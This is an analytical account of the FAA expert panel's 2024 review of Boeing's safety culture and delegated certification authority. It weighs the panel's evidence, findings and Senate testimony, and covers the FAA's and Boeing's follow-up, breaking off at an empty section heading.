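
The panel also decided that "the onus was on Boeing" to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so missing evidence counted against the company. When Boeing supplied no figures on whether its ODA reforms were working, panel members concluded that it was not actively monitoring them. That inference is reasonable, because Boeing had a strong incentive to hand over good results, but it is not certain. The Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025) is the record of an April 2024 hearing at which three panel members testified. When a senator asked about accident investigators' trouble getting information from Boeing, de Luis replied that lags did not surprise him in such a large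 and bureaucratic company.

The panel went beyond the narrowest reading of its task by examining pilots' influence at Boeing and the company's expertise in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. The panel recorded no decision by the FAA Administrator to add these topics. De Luis told senators that the panel could take up other safety concerns it identified, so in practice it widened its own task. Members also took notice of quality problems that became public while they worked, including the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024.

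### Documents, surveys and interviews

The full panel met for at least two hours a week for almost a year. In April 2023, members visited a Boeing site in the Seattle area, where the company's safety office and the administrators of its ODA presented their work. The panel then gathered evidence through three teams.

The document team analyzed more than 100 policies and procedures from the more than 4,000 pages that Boeing supplied. It identified 41 documents that defined the company's procedures, technical guidance and organizational structure. The House investigators had collected about 150 times as many pages as Boeing gave the panel, including minutes and presentations in which Boeing staff discussed what to tell the FAA. The panel described its own material mainly as policies, procedures and presentations prepared for it. Such documents are good evidence of what Boeing told its employees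 to do, but they only weakly indicate whether employees did it. Some of the documents also changed during the review.

The survey team analyzed seven existing surveys instead of conducting its own. The surveys came from Boeing and two unions: the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers, which represents assembly workers, and the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace. The team sorted thousands of answers into positive and negative for each part of the mandate. It relied mostly on interpretation, looking for "sentiments and nuances" even where a survey had produced numbers.

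The panel did not publish the surveys' questions, dates, response rates or percentages. Dillinger gave senators one figure from memory, that 95 percent of respondents to one of the surveys did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was. Without knowing which employees received that survey and how many answered, readers cannot tell how well the figure represents the whole company.

Interviews were the largest part of the panel's work. Over 11 weeks it held more than 250, each lasting at least an hour, at six Boeing sites or online. The Boeing interviewees ranged from production workers to senior executives and a board member. Those from the FAA included executives, managers and members of the teams that oversee ODA holders. The panel did not say how many people came from each organization. De Luis told senators that all 250 were Boeing employees, but the report's total includes FAA staff, so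 the Boeing number must be lower.

The interview team based its questions for FAA staff on the Act and on published descriptions of a good safety culture, and wrote its questions for Boeing staff to cover each part of the mandate. De Luis recalled that interviewers always asked Boeing staff which safety metric they were working toward, and usually got blank looks. Asking everyone the same question makes answers easier to compare, but the team developed its criteria for judging the answers only after the interviews, and the panel did not publish them. Developing criteria afterward is common in exploratory research because nobody knows in advance what people will bring up, but it also makes it easier for reviewers to choose criteria that fit the impression they have already formed.

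Interviews allow follow-up questions that a questionnaire does not. De Luis described a conversation with employees who checked finished aircraft before the FAA inspected them. They said they most often found debris left inside. They reported it and cleaned it up, and someone else was supposed to trace its source, but it kept appearing. A survey might have recorded only that these employees knew how to file a report. The follow-up question revealed that, as far as they could see, reporting had not stopped the problem.

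The panel compared Boeing with other companies only informally. Members visited American Airlines, where staff praised a program that lets employees report their own mistakes to the airline, the union and the FAA without being punished. Members who worked for other ODA holders could compare Boeing with their own employers, and Meshkati told the Senate Commerce Committee that those companies managed delegation correctly. But the panel did not interview staff at those companies as it did at Boeing, so it had no measured comparison and relied on favorable accounts from people who worked there.

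### Boeing's part in the review

Before the first meetings, members signed confidentiality agreements with both Boeing and the FAA. Section 103 did not call for the agreement with Boeing, and the panel did not publish its terms or explain why members accepted it. De Luis (2024) told senators in his written testimony, *Opening Statement*, that members "were required to sign" the agreements and that the report contains no information protected by them.

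Because of the agreements, members could not use assistants to help gather and examine evidence, so 24 people, most of them with other jobs, had to work through thousands of pages themselves. They also had to leave proprietary information out of the report. Boeing had stamped more than 4,000 pages as proprietary, and the report's list of referenced documents consists almost entirely of laws, regulations and other public material. Readers therefore cannot look at, for example, a procedure that the panel found confusing.

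All requests to Boeing went through two contacts the company had chosen. The panel worked out a process with them for obtaining documents. It recorded no vote to use its legal powers of access. Boeing answered document requests, handled the logistics of the interviews and sent its specialists to workshops. The panel thanked the company for its cooperation and did not accuse it of obstruction. But this arrangement meant Boeing knew what the panel was asking for and, very likely, whom it was meeting. The panel did not say who selected the interviewees.

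Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel did not report what the lawyers said. The lawyers may only have explained the process and the employees' rights, as company lawyers commonly do before an official inquiry. But even a neutral briefing reminds employees that their employer is paying attention, and it may have made people more guarded, since some unit members already feared retaliation.

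Boeing's influence would most likely have made its safety culture look better than it was. Employees who criticized the company did so in interviews it had helped arrange, which makes their criticism more credible, and favorable answers deserve more caution. But there was also some pressure in the other direction, since unions had their own disputes with management and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer a union survey.

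The panel had hoped for a collaboration. Its interviewers opened by saying they were "very interested in hearing your perspective", and members offered to share their experience of running safety systems. Boeing employees asked few questions in return, and some members thought they regarded the review as an audit. The panel treated this as a sign that Boeing was neglecting the "Seek" and "Listen" parts of its official slogan for good conduct, "Seek, Speak & Listen". This is some of the panel's weakest evidence, because its findings could have led to Boeing losing its ODA, and an employee who has just met with a company lawyer has good reasons not to ask questions.

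The panel's analysis also depended on the FAA, another organization under review. Data analysts from the agency's ODA office helped assess the interview and survey results, including what FAA employees had said about their managers. The panel still criticized the FAA, but an independent analyst would have been a better choice for that part of the work.

### What the evidence can support

The panel's main caveat, listed among its findings, was that it had assessed Boeing's culture "primarily through qualitative methods", though it knew quantitative ones existed. It recommended that Boeing commission regular assessments from outside professionals. When a senator asked about retaliation, De Luis said he had heard several employees say they had been transferred or denied an expected raise after voicing concerns. He added that these were anecdotes and that the panel had no authority to conduct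 a "statistically significant" review. Section 103 neither forbade nor expressly authorized a survey of employees.

A random sample of 250 employees would be large enough to estimate a company-wide percentage to within about six points either way, with 95 percent confidence. But the panel did not describe choosing its interviewees at random, and it used words such as "many", "some" and "a majority" instead of counting how many people said what. When it wrote that "a majority of Boeing employees" lacked a working knowledge of certain safety concepts, it could only have meant a majority of those it interviewed. Boeing's ODA unit alone had more than 1,000 members, and the panel did not say how many of them it spoke to.

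The evidence therefore cannot show how common fear of retaliation was at Boeing, whether it was more common than at Gulfstream, or whether matters had improved. Boeing had surveyed unit members in 2016, and asking the same questions again after the ODA's reorganization could have revealed a change, but the panel published no such comparison. It also did not establish whether each account of retaliation was true, which would have required the employee's personnel records and the manager's side of the story.

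A reviewer can reach some conclusions without a representative sample. If a company claims that its reforms have removed every opportunity for retaliation, the reviewer can disprove this by finding one unit member whose ordinary supervisor still influences their pay. Documents can show whether a written procedure exists, provided the company has handed over everything relevant. When people at several sites describe the same obstacle, it is unlikely to be one manager's fault, even if nobody knows how many employees have faced it.

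The panel's case is strongest where different kinds of evidence agree, because each has a different weakness. Boeing wrote the documents and had reason to make its procedures look good. The unions ran some of the surveys and had reason to publicize complaints. Interviewees could explain themselves at length, but their employer knew about the review and had briefed some of them. If all three kinds of evidence show the same problem, a single bias is unlikely to explain the agreement. That agreement is still weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because some people may have both answered a survey and been interviewed, and the three teams met regularly to develop the findings together.

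This support varies by finding. Engineers in the ODA unit told the panel that they still reported to their old supervisors after the reorganization, and the written procedures, which still described the old structure, confirmed their account. By contrast, the panel's finding that FAA managers had bypassed their own specialists to reach agreements with Boeing rests on interviews with FAA staff. The House committee had documented similar cases, which makes the accounts plausible, but the panel cited no document of its own to confirm them.

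Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Dillinger whether the panel had interviewed any whistleblowers, and Dillinger said that, as far as she could recall, it had not. She said this was outside the panel's purview and that members had not been aware of the whistleblowers at the time. She may have meant people who came forward in early 2024, but Cantwell's committee had already published a report based on whistleblowers' accounts in 2021. Whistleblowers could have given the panel names, dates and documents to check against Boeing's procedures. But because the panel left them out, its criticisms cannot be dismissed as the complaints of a few known opponents of the company.

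None of the 24 members dissented, although a finding needed only ten votes. De Luis credited the chairs with managing a "diverse and at-times unruly group". Boeing's unions, customers, suppliers and regulator had different reasons to object, but each accepted all 27 findings. Their agreement cannot make up for an unrepresentative sample, since all the members saw the same evidence.

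## What the panel found at Boeing and the FAA, February 2024

The panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations on February 26, 2024, in a report published by the FAA, *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. According to a short statement on the FAA's website, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), 44 of the recommendations were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. They fall into four groups.

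| Group | Findings | Recommendations to Boeing | To the FAA | To both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | 7 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety management system | 8 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Delegated certification | 7 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Other safety matters | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The totals overstate how many separate criticisms and proposals the panel made. Three recommendations on the safety management system repeat three on safety culture almost word for word. One finding praises a Boeing training program, and another describes the panel's own methods. The panel did not rank its recommendations. It called all of them necessary for aviation safety, so expanding that training program has the same standing as protecting people from retaliation.

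The panel's best-known conclusion appears without a number in the executive summary, which describes a "disconnect" on safety culture between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organization. Headlines repeated the word, including Axios' *Review finds "disconnect" between Boeing management and staff on safety* (2024). De Luis explained the disconnect in his written testimony to the Senate seven weeks later. Employees heard that safety was the company's first priority, but saw that this held only while they met their production milestones. They were told to speak up, but those who did got little feedback, and those who insisted could lose out in the next round of raises. Panel members had encountered this at almost every level and almost every site they visited.

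### Faults and missing proof

Most of the findings describe something the panel thought was wrong. In four, at least part of the finding is that the panel looked for something and could not find it. Its members had put the burden of proof on Boeing, so these gaps counted against the company.

| Finding | What the panel could not establish | What may still have been true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | That the airliner division had a clear and consistent channel for safety reports | A suitable channel existed, but employees did not understand it |
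| 6 | That managers recorded and resolved the concerns employees brought to them | Managers resolved many concerns without keeping a record |
| 17 | That Boeing's reforms of the ODA had any measurable effect | The reforms worked, but Boeing had no figures or did not share them |
| 24 | That written procedures protected pilots' safety concerns, whoever was in charge | Executives listened to pilots without a rule requiring it |

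Finding 5 is mixed, because employees also told the panel directly that the reporting systems confused them.

The panel made its broadest statement of this kind outside the numbered list. It had asked Boeing for proof that safety came above all other priorities. It wrote that the documents, survey answers and interviews "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched the company's own description. Senator Tammy Duckworth of Illinois said this should have been shocking but, after Boeing's recent conduct, was not. The panel did not define objective evidence, though a record of deliveries that managers had held back over safety doubts might have qualified. The panel established that Boeing failed to prove its commitment, which is a weaker claim than that Boeing had none.

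A safety management system (SMS) is supposed to include checks that a company's controls work, so missing proof is still a defect. If Boeing had no figures on its own reforms, it was not doing those checks properly.

### Safety culture

The panel found from its interviews and the unions' surveys that many Boeing employees could not explain the company's safety culture program or its purpose. A majority of the employees interviewed lacked a working knowledge of just culture and reporting culture, the two components Boeing had concentrated on. They were even less able to connect the other three components to the company's day-to-day work. The panel recommended that Boeing measure awareness of the program at each site and reduce the differences between sites.

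Not knowing the vocabulary is a fairly minor fault. A mechanic can report a mistake without having heard the term "reporting culture", and some interviewees did name everyday activities that fit the model. Boeing's definition of informed culture is more troubling. Reason's concept concerns what the people in charge know, but Boeing's documents defined it mainly as the duty of employees to complete their training and of managers to make sure they could get it. That definition covers passing information down to the workforce but doesn't require anyone to pass it up to executives.

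Boeing launched its online reporting portal, Speak Up, in 2019, and its main SMS document named it as a preferred way to report. Employees told the panel that they did not trust the portal's anonymity. They were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and when, and those who filed a report did not consistently learn what became of it. Part of the distrust may come from confusion between "confidential" and "anonymous", since Boeing introduced the portal for confidential reports, and someone who handles a confidential report may well know who sent it. The panel recommended that Boeing strengthen Speak Up's anonymity, explain the portal better, and update people promptly on their reports.

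Having several systems was not itself the problem. Dillinger told the Senate Commerce Committee that an employee who gets nowhere with one channel needs to know which to try next. De Luis had read that Speak Up reports rose by 500 percent after the door plug blowout of January 2024, but he did not know whether the increase was good, since it could reflect more trust, more defects or another reminder from management. He had asked Boeing in one of its last briefings how to interpret such numbers and never got a clear answer.

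Most employees preferred to tell their manager about concerns rather than use the reporting systems. This is often the quickest way to get something fixed, but the panel could not verify that managers handled these concerns systematically, and many of the concerns never entered Boeing's safety management system. De Luis gave senators the example of a worker who reports a problem at one station. The manager fixes it on the spot, and nobody finds out that another production line has the same problem. The panel recommended that Boeing document and track every safety concern that employees raise informally, and assess its risk.

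Reporting a safety concern to a manager also carries a risk for the employee. The panel learned that managers who decided on evaluations, pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from employees in their own reporting chain. It named no case in which a manager had abused this double role, but some employees hesitated to report because of the arrangement, which does damage even if every manager behaves well. The panel's main recommendation on this problem was to make investigations independent enough for employees to trust that nobody would retaliate.

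The expert panel also wanted Boeing and the FAA to extend the Aviation Safety Action Program, the type of scheme American Airlines staff had praised, to every Boeing site. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA already had such an agreement in Washington state. If a mechanic reports being unsure whether they put the locking pins in a panel, for example, the company first makes the aircraft safe and then asks what went wrong with the process or the training.

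Some panel members pointed out that a company with a properly working SMS would not need the program. De Luis agreed but said that Boeing was not such a company. He most valued the fact that reports reach management and the FAA together. He argued that if enough people had seen the design of MCAS, somebody would have objected to a system that could crash an aircraft when one sensor failed. Cantwell disagreed in part, saying that whistleblowers had objected to MCAS and nobody had listened. Her objection is strong, because showing a concern to more people does not oblige any of them to act on it.

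### The safety management system

Boeing's SMS procedures matched the international and FAA frameworks, but the panel objected that most people could learn very little from them about their own work. The manuals set out duties for those with SMS jobs, while everyone else had to infer theirs from documents about general conduct. De Luis compared this to teaching a teenager to drive by handing over the traffic statutes instead of the driver's manual.

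The documents also kept changing. Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, and the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". Someone who had learned the old version would have had to compare the two line by line to find what had changed. The panel recommended simpler documents that employees at all levels could follow, written with help from the unions.

Boeing had put most of its effort into safety risk management and some into safety policy, while the other two components lagged. Its figures on SMS training, for example, showed how many employees had completed a course but not what they had learned. The courses had improved, from academic material in 2021 to realistic scenarios in 2023. The panel also praised the SMS Champions Program, in which trained employees teach the principles to their own work groups.

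The SMS was supposed to be Boeing's overarching safety program, but the company also decided it should not disrupt older safety processes. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that protecting its existing systems was its "first and foremost concern". That was partly reasonable, since an established process may contain decades of engineering experience. But by 2024 Boeing was running two sets of processes side by side, and the panel could not tell which safety measures belonged to which. Employees in every type of job doubted that the new system would last. De Luis said interviewers often heard that Boeing would go back to its old ways once public attention moved elsewhere.

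The most consequential gap in this group was that Boeing had no detailed procedure for determining which business decisions affect safety, or for assessing the ones that do. It did have detailed procedures for assessing decisions about product safety, such as how to respond to a faulty part. The panel recommended that Boeing write one for business decisions.

Two examples show what such a procedure might catch. De Luis wrote to the Senate committee that many experienced engineers had left the year before because, under the company's retirement arrangements, staying would have cost them a large part of their savings. The panel blamed reorganization, downsizing and the relocation of headquarters for a decline in Boeing's expertise on how pilots interact with aircraft. Managers might reasonably have treated these as financial or administrative matters, and none involved a change to an aircraft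 that would automatically have prompted a safety assessment.

In the last finding of the group, the panel doubted that the FAA, which was preparing to require an SMS from manufacturers, could oversee Boeing's effectively. It recommended that the FAA publish a plan for training its engineers and inspectors, and agree with industry on clear measures of success. At the Senate hearing, Meshkati and de Luis said that, as they understood it, the FAA had an SMS only for air traffic control, and not for the staff who would judge Boeing's.

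### Executive pay and the "top priority"

The panel also examined what Boeing rewarded its executives for, using the company's 2023 proxy statement to shareholders. Part of each executive's annual bonus depended on a company score, which was 116 percent for 2022. Five operational measures, including product safety, contributed 15 points to that score. Product safety contributed 5 of the 116 points, or about 4 percent of that part of the bonus.

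An executive with a target bonus of $1 million and a personal rating that neither raised nor lowered it would have received $1.16 million, including $50,000 for product safety. With a score of zero on product safety, the executive would still have received $1.11 million.

Safety could affect pay in other ways. A committee of the board advised on each executive's safety performance, and since 2020 Boeing's rules had allowed the company to take back incentive pay from executives involved in serious safety violations. The long-term incentive program required executives to complete SMS training, although this rewards attendance more than results. The 4 percent figure shows that an executive who cared only about the annual bonus had little reason to put product safety first, but it describes one formula in one year, not how any executive made decisions. The panel noted that the formula might have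 changed for 2023. It based no numbered finding on the calculation and made no recommendation about pay.

The panel also recorded, without condemning it, that Boeing's safety policy had changed from calling safety a "top priority" to calling it a "foundation." Boeing made the change in August 2023, seven months after the FAA proposed a rule requiring manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organization's highest priority. In the 2020 Act, Congress had told the FAA to impose that requirement.

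The change in wording is weak evidence about Boeing's culture. The new wording is defensible. Dillinger quoted a former NASA safety chief who said that safety is not the mission but the way people carry it out, and calling safety a foundation expresses much the same idea. But it is much harder to tell when someone has violated a foundation than a priority. If a manager ships an aircraft on time with a known defect, schedule has taken priority over safety. The proposed rule did not yet bind Boeing, and the panel acknowledged that regulators would find either phrase difficult to enforce in daily operations.

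### Delegated certification

The report's strongest praise concerns the ODA, whose administration Boeing separated from its design engineers and business units in 2021. Meshkati told senators that unit members had previously belonged to the aircraft programs, which have deadlines and budgets to meet, and now reported through the engineering side of the company. The panel concluded that the change had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing communicated clearly that unit members were independent.

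Managers could still retaliate in two ways, through pay and through furlough ranking, which is the order in which a company sends people home when work runs short. For example, if a unit member rejected a test report and a certification project slipped by a month, a manager could, without making any threat, give the engineer a smaller raise or a worse furlough ranking at the next review. Some unit members told the panel that their leaders had begun to treat them differently after they raised concerns, or had changed their assignments when they hadn't asked for a change.

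The legal definition of interference does not fit such cases well. Besides conflicting duties, it covers "blatant or egregious" statements or behavior, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence someone improperly. A disappointing raise eight months later is not blatant, and it is hard to connect with the original decision. The panel recommended that Boeing look for improvements even when an investigation does not substantiate interference, and that it give all employees a clear way to dispute retaliation.

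The panel asked Boeing to finish moving engineers to their new supervisors, a transfer that in some cases existed only on paper. It did not directly recommend taking decisions about pay and furloughs away from the managers who might misuse them. De Luis went further at the hearing. He wanted the FAA to examine how a company organizes its ODA and to require independence in any decision that affects a unit member's livelihood. He said most engineers would stand their ground, but they should not have to risk their family's income to do so.

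Boeing's annual audit of its engineering unit members, which FAA rules require, had the same weakness. Boeing let an engineer's ordinary supervisor, who also influenced the engineer's pay and career, help judge how well the engineer had performed delegated work. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider whether excluding people outside the ODA from the audit would protect engineers better.

Meshkati and de Luis also raised the problem that some unit members were contractors, which does not appear among the 27 findings. De Luis said he was "very troubled" by this, because a contractor who makes an unwelcome decision can be out of a job the next day. He accepted that Boeing might need to bring back recently retired experts but thought this should be the exception.

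Measures against interference also had an unintended effect. Some employees hesitated to talk to unit members about compliance at all, and people could perceive a heated disagreement as interference. The panel wanted Boeing to explain that unit members may mentor colleagues and help them develop their evidence without this counting as interference.

The panel considered current staffing sufficient, but it also found that experienced people were leaving and that efforts to retain them were neither effective nor timely. The FAA offices that oversee the ODA were losing experienced people too. At sites away from the main factories at Renton and Everett, unit members felt less supported by ODA management, and some engineers outside Washington state felt isolated when making decisions.

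The most serious finding against the FAA came from interviews with agency staff, who described cases in which FAA managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either group. This is especially discouraging for unit members, who may resist pressure from Boeing to protect the government's interest and then see a government manager side with Boeing.

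FAA managers may have had good reasons in some of these cases, since overseers can be wrong. The panel recommended only that managers consult the oversight team before deciding a dispute. It did not ask them to record their reasons or to consult the unit member, so a manager could consult the team and still overrule everyone, as before.

The panel did not give a yes-or-no answer to Congress's question about Boeing's fitness for delegated work. It found that Boeing had enough facilities and staff and could follow its approved procedures, but it could not determine how far Boeing had instilled a commitment to safety in the people who supported the ODA. It did not recommend that the FAA limit or suspend Boeing's authority. When pressed at the hearing, de Luis said Boeing needed to prove it could do the work.

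### Pilots, human factors and the FAA's requests

Concerns from Boeing's pilots did not consistently reach the top decision-makers. Interviewees said this depended a great deal on who held executive positions at the time, and that the chief pilot lacked the standing of the chief engineer. The panel found no written procedure to ensure that pilots were heard regardless of the personalities involved. Dillinger said at the hearing that the people known as Boeing pilots now worked for a contractor, which she thought made it more important for them to have a formal voice.

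The panel recommended that the top pilot's authority match the job's responsibilities, and that Boeing formally acknowledge and answer every flight safety concern from its flight and test crews. The FAA could see the whole exchange on request. Such a process might have revealed the 2012 simulator result on MCAS that Boeing did not disclose, but only if the FAA had known enough to request the exchange.

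When Boeing was developing the 757 and 767, its human factors specialists worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the panel called the results "the gold standard". It attributed the later decline to administrative decisions to reorganize, decentralize and downsize, and to move the headquarters. The Air Current, an aviation news service, called this one of the most sweeping conclusions in five years of official reports on Boeing.

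The conclusion is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. The panel cited a 1983 article by the sociologist Charles Perrow for the good years, which cannot be evidence about the decades that followed, and it cited no document for the decline. When Cantwell asked Meshkati what moving a headquarters has to do with human factors, he answered that specialists do their best work close to the designers and referred her to a journalist's book on Boeing. Boeing accepted that it needed to rebuild. Senior managers told the panel they intended to make human factors a separate technical discipline with high priority, and the panel urged them to do so quickly.

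The panel also criticized the FAA for asking too much of unit members. FAA staff had good relationships with these members and sometimes requested information outside their delegated work, for example about suppliers or the safety of aircraft already in service. The panel recommended that the FAA stop pressing them for it.

This recommendation conflicts somewhat with the history of the 737 MAX, in which unit members did not pass on what they knew about MCAS. The panel reasoned that Boeing, as ODA holder, or the FAA itself should supply this sort of information, and that informal requests put unit members in an awkward position. The recommendation protects unit members, but it also closes an informal source of information in a company where, by the panel's own account, formal sources did not work well.

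The panel observed that Boeing had a plan for improving its SMS and ODA but had not completed it. It gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan with milestones for every recommendation, and asked the FAA to form a team from several disciplines to review the action plan and monitor progress.

### The Senate hearing of April 17, 2024

De Luis, Dillinger and Meshkati testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on April 17, 2024. They could speak more freely because the report was finished and the panel had dissolved, and they sometimes disagreed about how bad things were.

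Senator J. D. Vance of Ohio asked whether factory workers could stop the production line when they found a defect. De Luis said that, as he understood it, only a danger to workers' own safety would stop it. Employees wrote up everything else to be fixed later, which might mean taking apart finished work. He linked this practice to the door plug, which workers at Boeing had removed to replace rivets and then put back without the bolts. He said more inspectors would be welcome, but "you can't inspect your way to quality". He wanted to know why a mechanic would walk away from a door in that condition.

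After the hearing, Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia asked all three in writing whether Boeing had failed to establish an effective safety culture. De Luis described "significant shortfalls" throughout the company. Meshkati quoted the panel's phrase "inadequate and confusing implementation". Dillinger wrote, more mildly, that Boeing's safety culture was strong and effective in some places, improving in others, and in need of a great deal more attention in others. Her answer probably fits the evidence best, since the panel had found differences between sites.

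They also differed about the consequences. De Luis wrote that Boeing's cultural failures had resulted in two fatal accidents and one near-fatal one, all caused by a lack of focus on product safety over production targets. Meshkati thought culture could be the main explanation for many of Boeing's recent problems, especially MCAS. Dillinger described only what such failures might lead to. The panel had not investigated any accident, so its report does not prove the causal claims. These claims are reasonable opinions based on the members' expertise and on other inquiries, including the House committee's.

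Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, noted that there had been no fatal accidents on commercial jets in 2023, and he warned against legislating for its own sake while the FAA was still carrying out the 2020 Act. The accident record matters to passengers, but it is weak evidence about Boeing's culture, because fatal crashes are so rare that a manufacturer can have serious problems for years without one. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont asked whether the public was safe on a Boeing aircraft, Dillinger said she continued to fly on them. De Luis said he was worried about the MAX but would fly on one rather than drive if he had no other flight.

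None of the three called for an end to delegation. De Luis thought it was "here with us forever", because the world's experts on new aircraft technology work for the manufacturers and the FAA cannot employ them all. He thought the agency needed people who could understand those experts and judge how their work affects safety. In a written answer, he added that delegation depends on trust, which Boeing would need many years to restore. Duckworth was more critical of the program, saying on a press call that it "needs to be relooked at" (The Seattle Times, *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, 2024).

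Meshkati suggested that Congress create another panel modeled on section 103 to examine whether the United States was carrying out its national aviation safety program, including at the FAA. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri objected that the committee was holding a hearing about Boeing's safety practices without anyone from Boeing. Cantwell replied that the company would appear later and that the committee's first duty was to oversee the FAA.

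### First reactions and criticism

Boeing did not publicly contest any finding on the day of publication. In a statement printed by The Air Current, it said that it had supported the review transparently and had taken important steps to encourage employees to share their views, but that "there is more work to do." Boeing also promised in the statement to study the panel's assessment and learn from it, but it did not commit to adopting any particular recommendation. Before the April hearing, a Boeing representative declined to comment on de Luis's remarks, Fortune (2024) reported.

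The FAA said it would immediately begin a thorough review and make sure Boeing addressed the recommendations. It later agreed with all 53. Cantwell said in a Senate Commerce Committee statement that the FAA should hold Boeing accountable, and that both the agency and Boeing should listen to the machinists' and engineers' unions. Meshkati, who served on the panel, told The Air Current that the depth of its analysis was unprecedented and that its findings applied to other industries where failures kill people, such as health care, oil and gas, and nuclear power.

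The sharpest criticism came from the aviation consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, whose undated blog post *Expert Panel on BOEING ODA* compared the panel to a doctor who lists symptoms without naming the disease. The panel had reported that unit members feared retaliation but had not explained why managers would retaliate. In JDA's view, the explanation had to start with the board of directors, which should have studied the SMS in depth and helped choose the executive accountable for it.

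This criticism is largely fair. The panel calculated how little product safety counted in executives' bonuses, but it did not assess the performance of the board or the chief executive in any of its findings. The main exception is its explanation for the decline in human factors expertise, though it did not say who had made the decisions or why. A full diagnosis would have required board papers and budgets, and perhaps a longer review. The panel might also have found it harder to get 18 votes for recommendations about named executives or the board than for ones about training and procedures.

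Many of the recommendations are also vague. One reads, in full, "Mature all pillars of SMS." In another, the panel begins by observing that there "may be an opportunity for improvements". A regulator cannot easily tell when a company has carried out such a recommendation, and two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Others are specific enough to check, such as updating written procedures to reflect the new organization and giving the FAA a timeline for doing so. The panel left Boeing to supply the missing detail in its action plan. This let people who knew the company work out practical steps, but it also let Boeing propose its own definition of success.

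Meshkati later gave the diagnosis that JDA had missed, speaking only for himself. In his written answers to Warnock, he blamed Boeing's directors and leaders for the erosion of its safety culture in the two decades since it merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft manufacturer. He wanted Boeing to overhaul its board, give at least one of its two main unions a seat on it, and move its headquarters back to Seattle. He also nominated de Luis and DeFazio as directors, and said neither had asked him to.

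## How the FAA and Boeing responded, February 2024 to February 2025

### The 90-day order and the special audit

The panel had asked Boeing for an action plan within six months. On February 27, 2024, the day after the panel's report came out, FAA Administrator Mike Whitaker met Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, in Washington and told him to produce a plan within 90 days. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the plan had to cover the panel's findings and those of a special audit of Boeing's production, which the agency had not yet finished. Boeing also had to connect its SMS with its quality management system, the separate procedures for ensuring that each aircraft matches the approved design.

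Whitaker let Boeing write the plan. The Everett Herald's *FAA gives Boeing 90 days to develop plan* quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who thought the meeting could have gone worse for the company, because the FAA could have imposed a plan. The agency still gave detailed input and checked progress after 30 and 60 days. That made an inadequate plan less likely, but it also meant the FAA would later judge a plan it had helped to shape.

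The special audit had begun in January, after the door plug accident. FAA inspectors spent six weeks examining Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier in Wichita, Kansas, that built the 737's fuselage. The FAA announced that both companies had allegedly broken quality control requirements. It said the problems at Boeing involved manufacturing processes, parts handling and storage, and product control, but it withheld the details because its investigation was still open. At a June 2024 hearing, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (2025), Senator Cantwell described more than 100 individual audits. She cited news reports of 97 failures to meet FAA standards at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, though these totals do not indicate how serious the failures were.

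Cantwell asked why the FAA had not found these problems earlier, since it had carried out 298 ordinary audits in 2022 and 2023. She had requested a special audit a year before the accident, but the acting Administrator at the time replied that the ordinary ones made it unnecessary. Whitaker conceded that the agency's approach had been "too hands off, too focused on paperwork audits". The FAA initially sent 24 inspectors to the Boeing and Spirit factories. By June it had just over 30 there and was aiming for 55.

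### Boeing's plan and its six indicators

Boeing presented its plan on May 30, 2024, at a three-hour meeting. The FAA (2024) announced that the company would strengthen its SMS and employee reporting, simplify its work instructions, supervise suppliers more closely, improve training, and audit its own production more often. Boeing also had to explain how it would check that each change had worked. The panel had found that Boeing was unable to do this for its ODA reforms. Senior FAA officials would review the company's figures with it every week. A team of FAA specialists would assess whether the changes addressed the audit's findings and the panel's recommendations, much as the panel had proposed.

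The FAA told Boeing to choose key performance indicators that would show whether its production system was healthy. Boeing's web page *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, updated in July 2026, defines six.

| Indicator | What Boeing measures |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of current staff considered proficient in core skills |
| Rework on supplied parts | Hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants |
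| Shortages | Missing parts per day |
| Rework in final assembly | Hours per aircraft |
| Travelers | Unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Defects that earlier checks missed, per aircraft, before delivery |

The FAA and Boeing divide each indicator's values into green, yellow and red zones, and Boeing must take corrective action when a reading goes beyond the control limits. If the number of unfinished jobs per aircraft rises too far, for example, the company has to assess the risk and deal with the cause. Whitaker told senators in June 2024 that the indicators would have to stay green while Boeing increased production, although the FAA was still setting the zones.

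Kelly Ortberg, who replaced Calhoun in August 2024, said the FAA can see the figures at any time on a digital dashboard. The figures are not public, and Boeing's page gives neither the limits nor the current readings. Scott Hamilton, of the trade publication Leeham News, complained that the company had released little data to support its announcements of progress.

All six indicators concern production. They could reveal disorder like that before the door plug accident, when an aircraft moved down the line with repairs outstanding. But none measures whether engineers dare to raise concerns, or what happens to those who do. Four of them also depend on people recording defects and unfinished work. Rework hours, for example, can fall because workers have stopped reporting mistakes, so a factory with frightened employees could stay in the green zone.

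### What became of the culture recommendations

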